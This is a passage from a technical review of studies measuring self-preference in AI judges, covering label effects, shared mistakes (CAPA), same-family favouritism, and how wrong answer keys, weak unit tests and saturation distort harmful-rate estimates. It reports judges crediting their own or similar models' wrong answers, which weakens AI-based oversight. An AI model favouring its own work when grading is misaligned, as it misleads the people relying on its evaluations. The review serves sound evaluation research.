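With more than 2,000 examples per judge, these estimates are much more precise than those for mathematics. They partly support Mahbub and Feng's finding that only the larger models show harmful self-preference. Of the three judges, only Scout has a positive excess, which ranges from 5.8 to 8.0 points across its four rivals. Still, the excess is less than a fifth of Scout's harmful rate. The small judges accepted other models' wrong answers more readily than their own, again perhaps because many of those answers came from stronger models.

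Scout's excess doesn't have to come from authorship either, since some proxies may have chosen a different wrong option from the judge. If the proxies chose the same wrong option as the judge 60% of the time, as models do on MMLU, the toy judge would need to repeat its own error only a third of the time to show an excess of 6.5 points. Roytburg and colleagues did not extend their same-wrong-answer check to QuALITY.

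They also left out DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, two of the three judges in which Mahbub and Feng found the problem. They report only one excess per judge, so we don't know whether the synonyms reduce the excess or only the harmful rate. One could test this by making the same edits to the judge's wrong answer and to a proxy answer that chooses the same option. If both lost the same number of votes, the effect of the edits would have nothing to do with authorship.

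### Labels on material without a style

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose from the same 200 one-sentence story constraints, so wording could not reveal which model had made a selection. Each constraint described an event, a style, a character or a setting. Each model picked 20 as the most useful for a single story, and repeated this 30 times. The selections still differed enough between models that a simple classifier, which compared each selection with the most similar others, identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

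Each model then scored all 300 selections without knowing their source. It gave marks from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how far the elements depend on one another, and whether they make a story worth telling. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average than other models'. The gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 and 0.86 for GPT-5.5, while Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B gave their own selections lower averages, by 0.67 and 0.90 points. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly, so the high marks Kimi gave them were in line with most other judges' marks.

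To allow for this, Chae and colleagues fitted a regression:

score = constant + β · (1 if the selection is the judge's own) + judge + selector + selection.

The last three terms account for how strict each judge is, how highly the judges rate each model's selections in general, and how good the particular selection is, so β measures the extra credit a judge gives itself. It was 0.18 points with all ten judges and 0.003 (interval −0.05 to 0.06) without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3.

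Chae and colleagues left out those two judges because they barely distinguished between selections. For every quality, at least 81% of their marks fell on two neighbouring scores. A judge like this can appear biased without favouring anyone. Suppose the other judges rate its selections one point below average, while it gives everything the same score. The regression predicts that it will also mark its own selections down by a point, and treats the one-point difference as self-preference.

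The finding that blind self-preference vanishes applies only to the average judge. When Chae and colleagues let β differ between judges, its average was again indistinguishable from zero, but its standard deviation was between 0.41 and 0.63 points. If the mean is zero and the standard deviation is 0.5, about a third of judges favour or penalise their own selections by more than half a point. The study also has no answer key and defines quality as what the ten judges tend to agree on, so a taste they all share would count as quality.

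In a second experiment, they added labels. For each judge, they picked 40 pairs of selections. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model, and the judge had given the two nearly equal blind scores. The judge then scored every selection twice more, once labeled as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false. The average scores were as follows.

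| | Label: the judge's own | Label: another language model |
|---|---|---|
| Really the judge's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Really another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label shifted scores by 0.43 points and the true source shifted them by 0.02. The second figure is weak evidence about whether judges can recognize their own work, because Chae and colleagues chose pairs with nearly equal blind scores. They left the models unnamed, which avoided the effects of reputation. Those effects had complicated an earlier study, where the name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them.

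They compared these scores with the blind ones to see which way each label pushed.

| Judge | Label: the judge's own | Label: another language model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
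| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Averaged over the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores by 0.15 points and the "other" label lowered them by 0.28, so the "other" label accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. This may reflect a bias against language models in general more than a preference for the judge's own work. A third label, such as "a human writer", would help distinguish the two.

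Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, which Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so it did not make the judge more generous on every criterion.

If a judge scores the same material differently depending on its label, that is a bias even without an answer key. But labels can't explain the harmful rates in the earlier experiments, because the judges saw none. The label effect matters mainly when a judge knows the source, for example when a model reviews its own draft. Chae and colleagues leave open whether labels would have the same effect on tasks with an answer key, where a judge has a firmer basis for its scores.

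Anthropic's tests with transcripts labelled as Claude's found effects similar in size to those for the research proposals. With Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges, the label raised ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of the system card that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed more favouritism, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in between. *The Quiet Bundling*, which tested coding agents as reviewers, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 did not rate their own company's code more favourably.

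### Measuring shared mistakes

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked whether judges favour models that make the same mistakes as they do, regardless of who developed those models. This required a measure of similarity that doesn't simply reflect accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions if their errors are independent.

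Their measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. On a multiple-choice question, let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that the two models give to option o. The observed agreement is the sum of p₁(o) · p₂(o) over the options, averaged over all questions. Let q₁ and q₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and k the number of options. Then

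expected agreement = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)/(k − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

CAPA is 0 for models that agree only as often as their accuracy implies, and approaches 1 for models that always give the same answer.

Suppose that two models answer 100 four-option questions with complete certainty and each gets 80 right. Both are right on 72 questions and both are wrong on 12. Independent models with the same accuracy would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or about 65%, of the questions. If the two models choose the same wrong option on 9 of the 12 questions, they agree on 81% and CAPA is 0.45. If they choose different wrong options on all 12, they agree on 72% and CAPA is 0.19. An older measure, error consistency, is 0.5 in both cases because it uses only whether each model was right.

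Goel and colleagues used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro that make sense without their answer options. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers marked the multiple-choice answers against the answer key and used them to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. Nine judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without a reference answer. A model's score from a judge is the share of its free-text answers that the judge marked right.

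Scores rose with similarity for every judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. A fair judge could produce much of this, since accurate models deserve high scores and also resemble accurate judges. With the answer key, Goel and colleagues could hold accuracy constant by fitting both variables at once. For Qwen2.5-72B the result was

score = 0.06 + 0.47 × CAPA + 1.04 × accuracy.

If two models are equally accurate but one has a CAPA with the judge that is 0.1 higher, that model's expected score is almost 5 points higher. With Llama-3.1-8B as judge, the difference is more than 11 points. Similarity remained significant for all nine judges. With accuracy held constant, its correlation with the score ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B.

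One likely explanation is that judges accept wrong answers that match their own, as the toy judge does. For eight of the nine judges, the regression covers 38 of the 39 models, apparently all except the judge itself, so the cause can't be that judges are grading answers they wrote themselves.

The main weakness is that accuracy was measured on multiple-choice answers, while the judges scored free-text answers. Goel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 chat models did particularly well in free text compared with multiple choice. In their opening example, Qwen2.5-72B gave Qwen2.5-7B a score of 71% and Llama-3.1-70B only 67%, although their multiple-choice accuracies were 41% and 51% respectively. If Qwen2.5-7B was better at free text than its 41% suggests, it deserved some of its high score. The regressions have the same problem wherever the models most closely related to a judge are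 also unusually good at free text.

Goel and colleagues also caution that they have shown only a correlation. Establishing a cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without changing the model's abilities, and no one has a reliable way to do that. A partial substitute would be to compare, on individual questions, how often judges accept wrong answers that match their own with how often they accept other wrong answers.

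### Judges from the same family

*Who Judges Matters*, a study from September 2026, tests whether judges favour responses from their own model family. For each of 194 open-ended prompts, judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared responses from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts.

The researchers held the candidate fixed and compared judges, to see whether a family gets more support from its own judge than from the others. Measuring how much more a judge supports its own family than the other three would confuse favouritism with quality, because a judge from the strongest family should support that family most. Support is the share of comparisons that a candidate wins, with ties counting as half. The last two columns are in percentage points.

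| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Corrected measure | Obvious measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi unbiased by the obvious measure, but the corrected measure gives both the same bias. A judge's support for a candidate can be written as 0.5 + b + γ, where b is the candidate's general strength and γ is the extra support this judge gives it. With four families, the obvious measure equals 4/3 · (b + γ) and the corrected one equals 4/3 · γ. Qwen's b is positive and Yi's is negative, so the obvious measure overstates Qwen's bias and understates Yi's.

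The average lift is 6.7 points (interval 5.3 to 8.4), and it may be an underestimate. In 55% of pairs, judges named different winners when the order of the answers was swapped. These pairs count as ties, so the total leaves out any favouritism in them.

This design rules out general quality as an explanation, but not quality that only some judges appreciate. A Qwen judge may share Qwen's factual errors, taste or phrasing, and there is no answer key to tell these apart. Two human annotators also compared responses and agreed on the better one in 248 of the pairs. Including their verdicts in the analysis did not reduce the family effect, but they often disagreed on other pairs, so their labels are a rough guide to quality.

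Familiarity again seems to be involved. Responses from a judge's own family were much more predictable to it, with a typical perplexity of about 2 versus about 4 for other families. When the researchers added predictability to their regression, the coefficient for family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They do not claim that familiarity causes 61% of the effect, because the same qualities may make a response both predictable to a judge and good in its assessment. One could repeat the design on mixed pairs with an answer key and look only at the wrong responses. Extra support from the family's own judge would be harmful by definition, and proxies with the same wrong answer could show how much of it came from shared mistakes.

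Choosing a judge from outside the family can avoid favouritism within it, but does less against shared mistakes, especially among strong models. Kim and colleagues found, across 71 models, that two models chose the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same developer, and more than 5 points more often if one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher. Goel and colleagues found, among 130 models, that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar overlap between language models and a "decision model", a type of judge that vendors offer as a cheaper and faster alternative for marking against a rubric. Even with high reasoning effort, language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors.

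## Where the answer key is wrong, incomplete or too easy

All the measures described so far depend on the answer key being right. If it is wrong, a judge that prefers its own correct answer will appear to show harmful self-preference. A key can also fail less obviously, when tests miss a bug in a program or bad reasoning leads to a correct final answer.

### Faulty questions in MMLU

For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, 100 from each subject. The experts looked for each question's original source, then decided for themselves whether the answer key was right. The estimated share of faulty questions in MMLU, adjusted for subject size, is 6.49%.

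| Fault | Share of all questions |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% |
| Wrong option given as the answer | 1.42% |
| No correct option | 0.62% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |

Only about a fifth of the faults are wrong keys, and they cluster in a few subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty and 33 had a wrong key, while nine subjects had no faults. The key for one formal logic question marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C wrong, although the two are equivalent.

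Later audits found lower rates of faulty questions in other samples. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rejected 2 of 270 high-school mathematics questions from MMLU as badly written and found no wrong answer keys among the rest. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) used 1,000 MMLU questions. Gema's experts had checked 373 of them and marked 9 (2.4%) as faulty. The rate in any one experiment's sample may therefore differ noticeably from the average.

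### Why wrong keys affect strong judges most

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and that a judge answers 94% of questions correctly whether the key is right or wrong. It makes 57 errors on the 950 questions with a right key. On the other 50, it gives 47 correct answers that are marked wrong. Ignoring its other 3 answers, it appears to fail about 104 questions, but 47 of those answers (45%) are correct. A judge that is right only half the time appears to fail about 500 questions, and 25 of those answers (5%) are correct.

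In general, if e is the share of questions with a wrong key and a is the share that the judge truly gets right,

share of apparent errors that are correct answers = e·a / (e·a + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

When the judge's true error rate equals the key's, the key is wrong in half of the cases where the two disagree. At the 1.42% key error rate that Gema and colleagues found, the key would be wrong in 18% of disagreements with a judge that is right 94% of the time, and in about 8% with one that is right 85% of the time.

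These questions count toward the harmful rate only if the rival's answer matches the wrong key, since otherwise both responses count as wrong. Suppose the rival is right half the time and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options. Suppose also that both judges always choose their own answer when it is correct, and choose it half the time when it is really wrong.

| | Judge right 94% of the time | Judge right 50% of the time |
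|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the judge has really made an error | 29 | 238 |
| Pairs where the judge is right and the key is wrong | 8 | 4 |
| True harmful rate | 50% | 50% |
| Measured harmful rate | 61% | 51% |

Both judges are equally biased, but the strong one looks worse by 10 points. The gap would be larger if the rival rarely solved the questions that the strong judge fails, because fewer genuine pairs would then dilute the false ones. It would also be larger if the wrong answer in the key were an easy mistake to make. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that many keys in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, treat exponential processes such as depreciation as linear. A weak model may well make the same simplification and match the key, while a strong model calculates correctly and is marked wrong.

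*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses this pattern to find wrong keys. On a sound question, stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones, and on a wrongly keyed question they match it less often. The study fits a curve to the responses of 114 models on each question:

P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−s(θ − b))).

Here θ is a model's ability, b the question's difficulty, s the steepness of the curve, c the floor, and d the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. The method fits the curve with d fixed at 1 and again with d fixed at 0, and flags the question if the second fit is better. Of the 200 questions it flagged most strongly, 95% had wrong labels according to GPT-5.4, which decided after weighing the judgments of several other strong models.

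Chen and colleagues found that the harmful rate on MMLU tended to rise with a judge's ability. Wrong keys would push the rate in that direction. In pairs where the rival matched the key and Qwen2.5-72B did not, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 100% of the time against Llama-3.2-1B, a very weak model, and 20.7% of the time against GPT-4o. Wrong keys would also produce a gap like this, because a weak rival is more likely than a strong one to match a wrong key.

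Wrong keys can't explain much of it, though. Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 questions at random, so we would expect about 14 wrong keys, and Llama-3.2-1B would probably match only a few of those. The next two Qwen models must have had at least 49 and 52 such pairs, given their rates of 98.0% and 98.1% against the same rival. It seems more likely that the small model's explanations were unconvincing even when it picked the right option. Checking this directly would take little work, because Gema's experts have already labelled about 40% of MMLU, and so roughly 400 of the 1,000 questions. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Roytburg and colleagues report removing the faulty questions.

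### Whether proxy answers remove the effect

A proxy answer only has to be wrong according to the key. Suppose the true answer is B, but the key says C, and the judge answered B while the rival answered C. If the proxy also answered B, the judge will vote for it as readily as for its own answer, and the difference between the two rates will correctly be zero. If the proxy answered D, the judge has to choose between two wrong answers and may pick at random. The question then adds 50 points to the judge's excess, although the judge has only preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one.

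In the example above, suppose the proxies, like the rival, are right half the time. On the wrongly keyed questions, 60% of the proxy answers that count as wrong are actually correct. The judge votes for a proxy answer 80% of the time and for its own 100% of the time, a difference of 20 points. These questions supply 8 of the strong judge's 37 pairs, so the judge shows an excess of about 4 points even with no self-preference. If 1.42% of the keys were wrong, the excess would be about 1 point.

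Proxies therefore remove most, but not all, of the effect. Using only proxies that gave the same final answer as the judge removes nearly all the rest, because both answers are then equally right or wrong, whether or not the key is correct. In Roytburg and colleagues' data, three large judges still showed an excess of 8 to 13 points under that restriction, so wrong keys are unlikely to be the cause.

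The key is also worth rechecking when a judge and most of its proxies give the same "wrong" answer. *From Small to Large* (2026) offers some evidence from medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys of 612 questions without seeing other models' answers, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined each key that Claude flagged. On 94 questions, all twelve models in the study had missed the keyed answer and at least eight had agreed on another. The auditor and reviewer both faulted the key in 59 of these (63%), compared with 60 of the 445 questions (13%) on which the four leading models disagreed.

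In 45 of the 59 cases, the reviewer's own answer was the one the models had agreed on. The models may have been right, but a model that audits a key can also share their mistakes, so this evidence is weaker than an audit by doctors. Removing all 125 questions with faulty keys raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed their ranking. Faulty keys can distort a harmful rate more than a ranking, because the rate uses only the questions that the judge appears to have failed.

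Wrong keys can also make models seem to share more mistakes than they do. Suppose two judges are each right 94% of the time and make unrelated errors. If 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong, both judges would appear to fail about 50 of the same questions, and they would agree on about 44 of those because both were right. This may explain some of the agreement that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found among strong models.

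### What unit tests miss

For code, the answer key is a set of tests, and its quality depends on how many inputs the tests cover. The original MBPP has three tests per problem, according to *Data-efficient LLM Fine-tuning for Code Generation* (2025). Chen and colleagues used MBPP+, as did Roytburg and colleagues. According to *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025), MBPP+ has about 35 times as many tests as the original, which works out to roughly 100 per problem.

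The additional tests come from EvalPlus, a framework introduced in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). EvalPlus has a language model suggest test inputs, then generates many more by slightly changing existing ones. On HumanEval, a similar benchmark, it caught a significant number of wrong programs that had passed the original tests. HumanEval averaged 9.6 tests per problem and MBPP has three, so MBPP probably let through at least as many wrong programs.

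If a function should return the second-largest distinct number in a list, a program that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last number will pass any test in which no number repeats. Given 3, 5, 5, it returns 5 instead of 3, so a test with that list exposes the error.

Adding tests can only turn passes into failures. Some pairs in which both programs had passed therefore become mixed, with one program passing and the other failing. Some mixed pairs drop out because both programs now fail, but the two programs in a mixed pair never swap results. The new mixed pairs are harder to judge because the faulty program fails only on unusual inputs, so a judge that prefers its own faulty program may simply have missed the bug.

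Extra tests can also add errors to the key. If the task does not specify how to treat repeated numbers, 5 is a defensible output for 3, 5, 5, and a new test that expects another answer fails a reasonable program. MBPP+ reduces this risk by keeping only problems that people have checked for clear wording.

Even 100 tests cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Suppose the judge's own program fails a test, while the rival's passes them all but has a bug that no test reveals. Both programs are wrong, so the pair should not count, but a vote for the judge's own program still adds to the harmful rate. Proxy answers handle this case well because the rival's program is the same in both comparisons, so a judge that has noticed the hidden bug will tend to vote against it whoever wrote the alternative. The EvalPlus paper suggests a more thorough remedy of combining tests with formal verification,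 where a computer checks a proof that the program meets its specification on every permitted input.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Few answers in the key for MATH, the dataset MATH500 is drawn from, seem to be wrong. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics check step-by-step solutions for errors. In fewer than 1% of cases, a solution's final answer differed from the key but the experts could find no error in the solution, and most of those cases were Olympiad problems. However, the experts could see the reference solutions, which may have made them less likely to question the key.

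Comparing answers with the key can also introduce errors. Roytburg and colleagues describe their method as exact string matching, which would mark 0.5 wrong where the key has 1/2 unless the program first puts answers into a standard form. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* treats such grading faults as a separate category from wrong keys and ambiguous questions.

A bigger concern for MATH500 is that the key covers only the final answer. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. The ProcessBench experts examined solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models and marked the earliest faulty step, if any, in each. The table shows how often they found a faulty step in solutions with a correct final answer.

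| Problem set | Level | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

These rates are approximate. Three experts had to agree on each solution, and the researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because too few did.

A judge may be right to mark down such a solution. In these experiments, judges are told to pick the more accurate response only for code. For mathematics and MMLU, they are told to assess the "quality" of two answers, so a judge that penalises a rival for an invalid step is following its instructions, even if the rival's final answer is right and its own is wrong.

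Faulty reasoning behind correct answers could account for only part of the harmful rate. If correct responses contained faulty steps as often as they do on MATH, a judge that rejected every such response and picked every correct response with sound reasoning would have a harmful rate of 19%. Roytburg and colleagues measured rates from 21% to 54% on MATH500. However, the problems that a strong judge fails tend to be hard ones, where faulty steps are more common. As with hidden bugs, the rival's solution stays the same when a proxy's solution replaces the judge's own, so an objection to the rival's reasoning should raise the judge's votes for its own solution and for the proxy's about equally.

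Asking the judge for its reasons would help show whether it had found a real flaw, but pointing to the right step is not enough. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that agreed with human experts on which step was faulty in a handshake problem, but then "corrected" the answer to 22 instead of 12. A model therefore gets credit in that study only if its correction also leads to the right answer. Experimenters could apply the same rule to a judge that rejects a correct final answer.

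### When strong models make almost no errors

The harmful rate can be measured only on questions a model gets wrong, and the strongest models now get very few wrong. Chen and colleagues already had small samples with 2024 models. Vendrow and colleagues note that by early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on both MMLU and MATH.

Suppose a judge solves 97.5% of the problems in a benchmark and its rival solves half of the rest. An experimenter would need 8,000 problems to obtain 100 pairs in which only the rival is right. Even then, the standard error of the harmful rate would be about 5 percentage points.

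The few remaining failures are also the most likely to come from a faulty answer key. Once a judge's true error rate falls to that of the key, half of its apparent errors are correct answers. Vendrow and colleagues re-examined samples from fifteen older benchmarks on which models already scored highly. On most of these benchmarks, faulty questions or keys accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

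Some real failures remained after cleaning, so a cleaned benchmark can still provide genuine errors, though not many. In one question, a person stirred coffee with a pen, which "turned out to be a bad idea, because it got full of ink", and the model must decide whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. Most of the models in the study got this wrong, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3.

Their cleaning method suits the study of self-preference. They manually checked every question on which at least one model disagreed with the key, then corrected the key or dropped the question. This misses wrong keys that all the models match, but those questions never produce a mixed pair, so they can't distort the harmful rate.

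### Harder tasks and machine-checked proofs

Harder problems can reduce saturation, but their answer keys are also harder to check. In ProcessBench, three experts agreed at once on 92% of the MATH solutions they judged sound and 80% of those from Omni-MATH. For solutions with errors, they agreed at once on 59% for MATH and 48% for Omni-MATH.

Proofs written for a proof assistant such as Lean avoid some of this difficulty. The program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so an accepted proof can't reach a right conclusion through a faulty step. An experimenter could show a judge two proofs of the same theorem, without letting it run the program, and ask which is valid. Strong models can now write long proofs of this kind, and the experimenter can choose theorems hard enough that the models often fail.

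The key would still have limits. Someone has to translate the problem into formal language, and a proof of a mistranslated statement passes the check without solving the intended problem. A single misspelt name can also make a proof fail, and that proof is then marked just as wrong as one with no workable idea. The proxy control would also need to change. All attempts at a theorem have the same conclusion, so experimenters could not match proxies on a wrong final answer. They might instead match them on the step where the program rejects the proof.

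### Memorised questions

MMLU, MATH and MBPP have been public for years, so models may have seen their questions and answers in training. Gema and colleagues found that in two subjects, professional law and formal logic, models matched the key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. They suggest that the models may have memorised the key. But most of the faulty questions in both subjects had more than one correct option (11 of 18 in law and 9 of 13 in logic), and a model can match the key on those by choosing a correct option, without having memorised it.

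*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* gives a clearer case. One reward model, a judge trained to score responses, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels the method detected in preference benchmarks, while other reward models agreed with 38%. The first model's training data included 40 million pairs from public collections, which may have overlapped with the benchmarks. Its developers may also have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, and the responses alone can't show which happened.

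Memorisation can distort the measurement in either direction. A judge that has memorised a wrong key gives the wrong answer but is marked right, so if it prefers that answer to a rival's correct one, the preference counts as legitimate. If the rival has memorised the key and the judge has not, the judge's harmful rate can look too high. In the earlier example, all 104 of the strong judge's apparent errors would become mixed pairs, and its measured harmful rate would be 73% when the true rate is 50%.

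New problems, such as those from the recent programming contests that Pombal and colleagues used, reduce the risk of memorisation. But fewer people have worked through them, so more of the errors in their answer keys may still be undiscovered.

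## Tasks without an answer key

People mostly use AI judges for work that no program can check, such as advice, translations, summaries and conversation. To separate merit from bias on these tasks, researchers need a substitute for the answer key. They have tried outside models' verdicts, human votes, pairs of answers chosen to be equally good, and a panel's average opinion. Any of these can be wrong about an answer's quality, and the error can look like self-preference or hide it.

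### Outside judges as the reference

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compare the share of pairs that a judge awards to itself with the share that three outside models award to it. (They are a different group from Chen, Wei and colleagues, who ran the first large experiment with answer keys.) Let δ be the difference in quality between the judge's answer and the rival's, and b the extra credit that the judge gives its own work. They assume that

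probability that the judge prefers its own answer = σ(δ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

An unbiased judge would have b = 0, so they define

bias score = average over all questions of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)].

No one can observe δ directly. In practice, the first term is the judge's win rate according to its own verdicts, and the second is its win rate according to the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. None of these three belongs to the families under test (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2). A judge that awards itself 60% of pairs when the outside models award it 50% scores 10 points. The method assumes that the outside models' errors average out.

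The researchers took 500 prompts each from AlpacaEval (general instructions), WMT19 (German–English translation) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own response in 52.3% of its pairs with Llama-3.1-70B. The outside models chose Qwen's response in 54.5%, so Qwen's score is −2.2 points. Comparing Qwen only with Llama, which chose Qwen's response in 50.0%, would suggest slight favouritism.

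Small models scored much higher. Against the same rival, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B only 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models show less self-preference and recommend them as judges. But a judge that flipped a coin would pick its own answer in half the pairs. If the outside models picked that judge's answer in only 8% of pairs, it would score 42 points despite having no self-preference.

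The score subtracts one average from another, so errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Qwen2.5-72B's negative score therefore doesn't show that its harmful rate is low.

The outside models also have less influence on the result than it seems. For two models A and B judging the same pairs, the shares that the outside models award them add up to 100%, so

score of A + score of B = A's share by its own verdicts + B's share by its own verdicts − 100%.

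The outside judges don't affect the total bias, only how it is divided between the models. The base versions of Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, which had no chat training, scored 0.4 and 21.6 points in the main experiment. In a later experiment without DeepSeek-V3 on the panel, they scored 3.3 and 18.7. Both pairs add up to 22.0, so removing one outside judge appears to have moved about 3 points of bias from the small model to the large one.

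In that later experiment, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' replies in the same style. With an "attractive" style, the scores fell from 3.3 to 1.4 and from 18.7 to 7.2. Chen, Wang and colleagues infer that style contributes to self-preference. They checked that rewriting largely preserved the replies' meaning, but DeepSeek-V3 is a strong model and may still have improved the weaker replies. That would bring the two models' win rates closer to 50% and lower the score of a judge that was only guessing.

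To check the outside models against people, the researchers had annotators compare replies by Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B to 100 prompts. The annotators preferred the 70B reply in 63% of pairs and the outside models preferred it in 66%, but the annotators and the models agreed on only 74% of pairs. These figures imply that the annotators preferred the 70B reply in 11 or 12 of the 34 pairs where the outside models preferred the 8B reply. A 70B judge that always agreed with the annotators would therefore have a harmful rate of about a third by the outside models' labels.

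### The same responses with proxy answers

Roytburg and colleagues used the responses and labels that Chen, Wang and colleagues had released. They labeled each pair with the outside models' majority verdict, calculated a harmful rate from those labels, and then applied their proxy control. On these tasks, a proxy answer is another model's response that the outside models also rated below the rival's. For the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues' study, GPT-5 supplied the labels, using a prompt that the researchers had first tuned against a small set of human judgments.

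Every positive excess in the table is statistically significant.

| Task | Judge | Harmful rate (%) | Excess (points) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8 | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7 | −0.4 | 1,369 |
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4 | −2.3 | 1,370 |
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6 | 4.9 | 2,261 |
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9 | 9.2 | 900 |
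| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3 | 11.9 | 873 |
| AlpacaEval | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 6.8 | 2,038 |
| AlpacaEval | Gemma-2-9B | 43.5 | 22.9 | 324 |
| Translation | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 3.1 | 543 |
| Translation | Llama-3.1-8B | 42.4 | 3.1 | 690 |
| Translation | Gemma-2-9B | 23.3 | 8.1 | 147 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.4 | 11.7 | 441 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 37.6 | 9.1 | 559 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemma-2-9B | 28.9 | 12.3 | 283 |
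| CNN summaries | GPT-4 | 49.2 | −17.8 | 59 |
| CNN summaries | GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | −22.2 | 114 |
| XSUM summaries | GPT-4 | 47.2 | −22.8 | 104 |
| XSUM summaries | GPT-3.5 | 50.0 | −19.8 | 173 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B voted about as a random judge would, choosing its own inferior replies 49.8% of the time and other models' inferior replies 50.0% of the time. The control reverses the conclusion about size because, among the Qwen judges, the harmful rate falls as the models get larger, but its excess over the control rate rises from about zero to almost 12 points.

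On MMLU, by contrast, the harmful rate tended to rise with model size. The difference may arise because a model that gets a factual question wrong probably lacks the knowledge to judge answers to it, whereas a model that writes the worse of two letters may still recognize that the other is better, especially if it is large. The objection that judges fail because the questions are too hard for them is therefore weaker on open-ended tasks.

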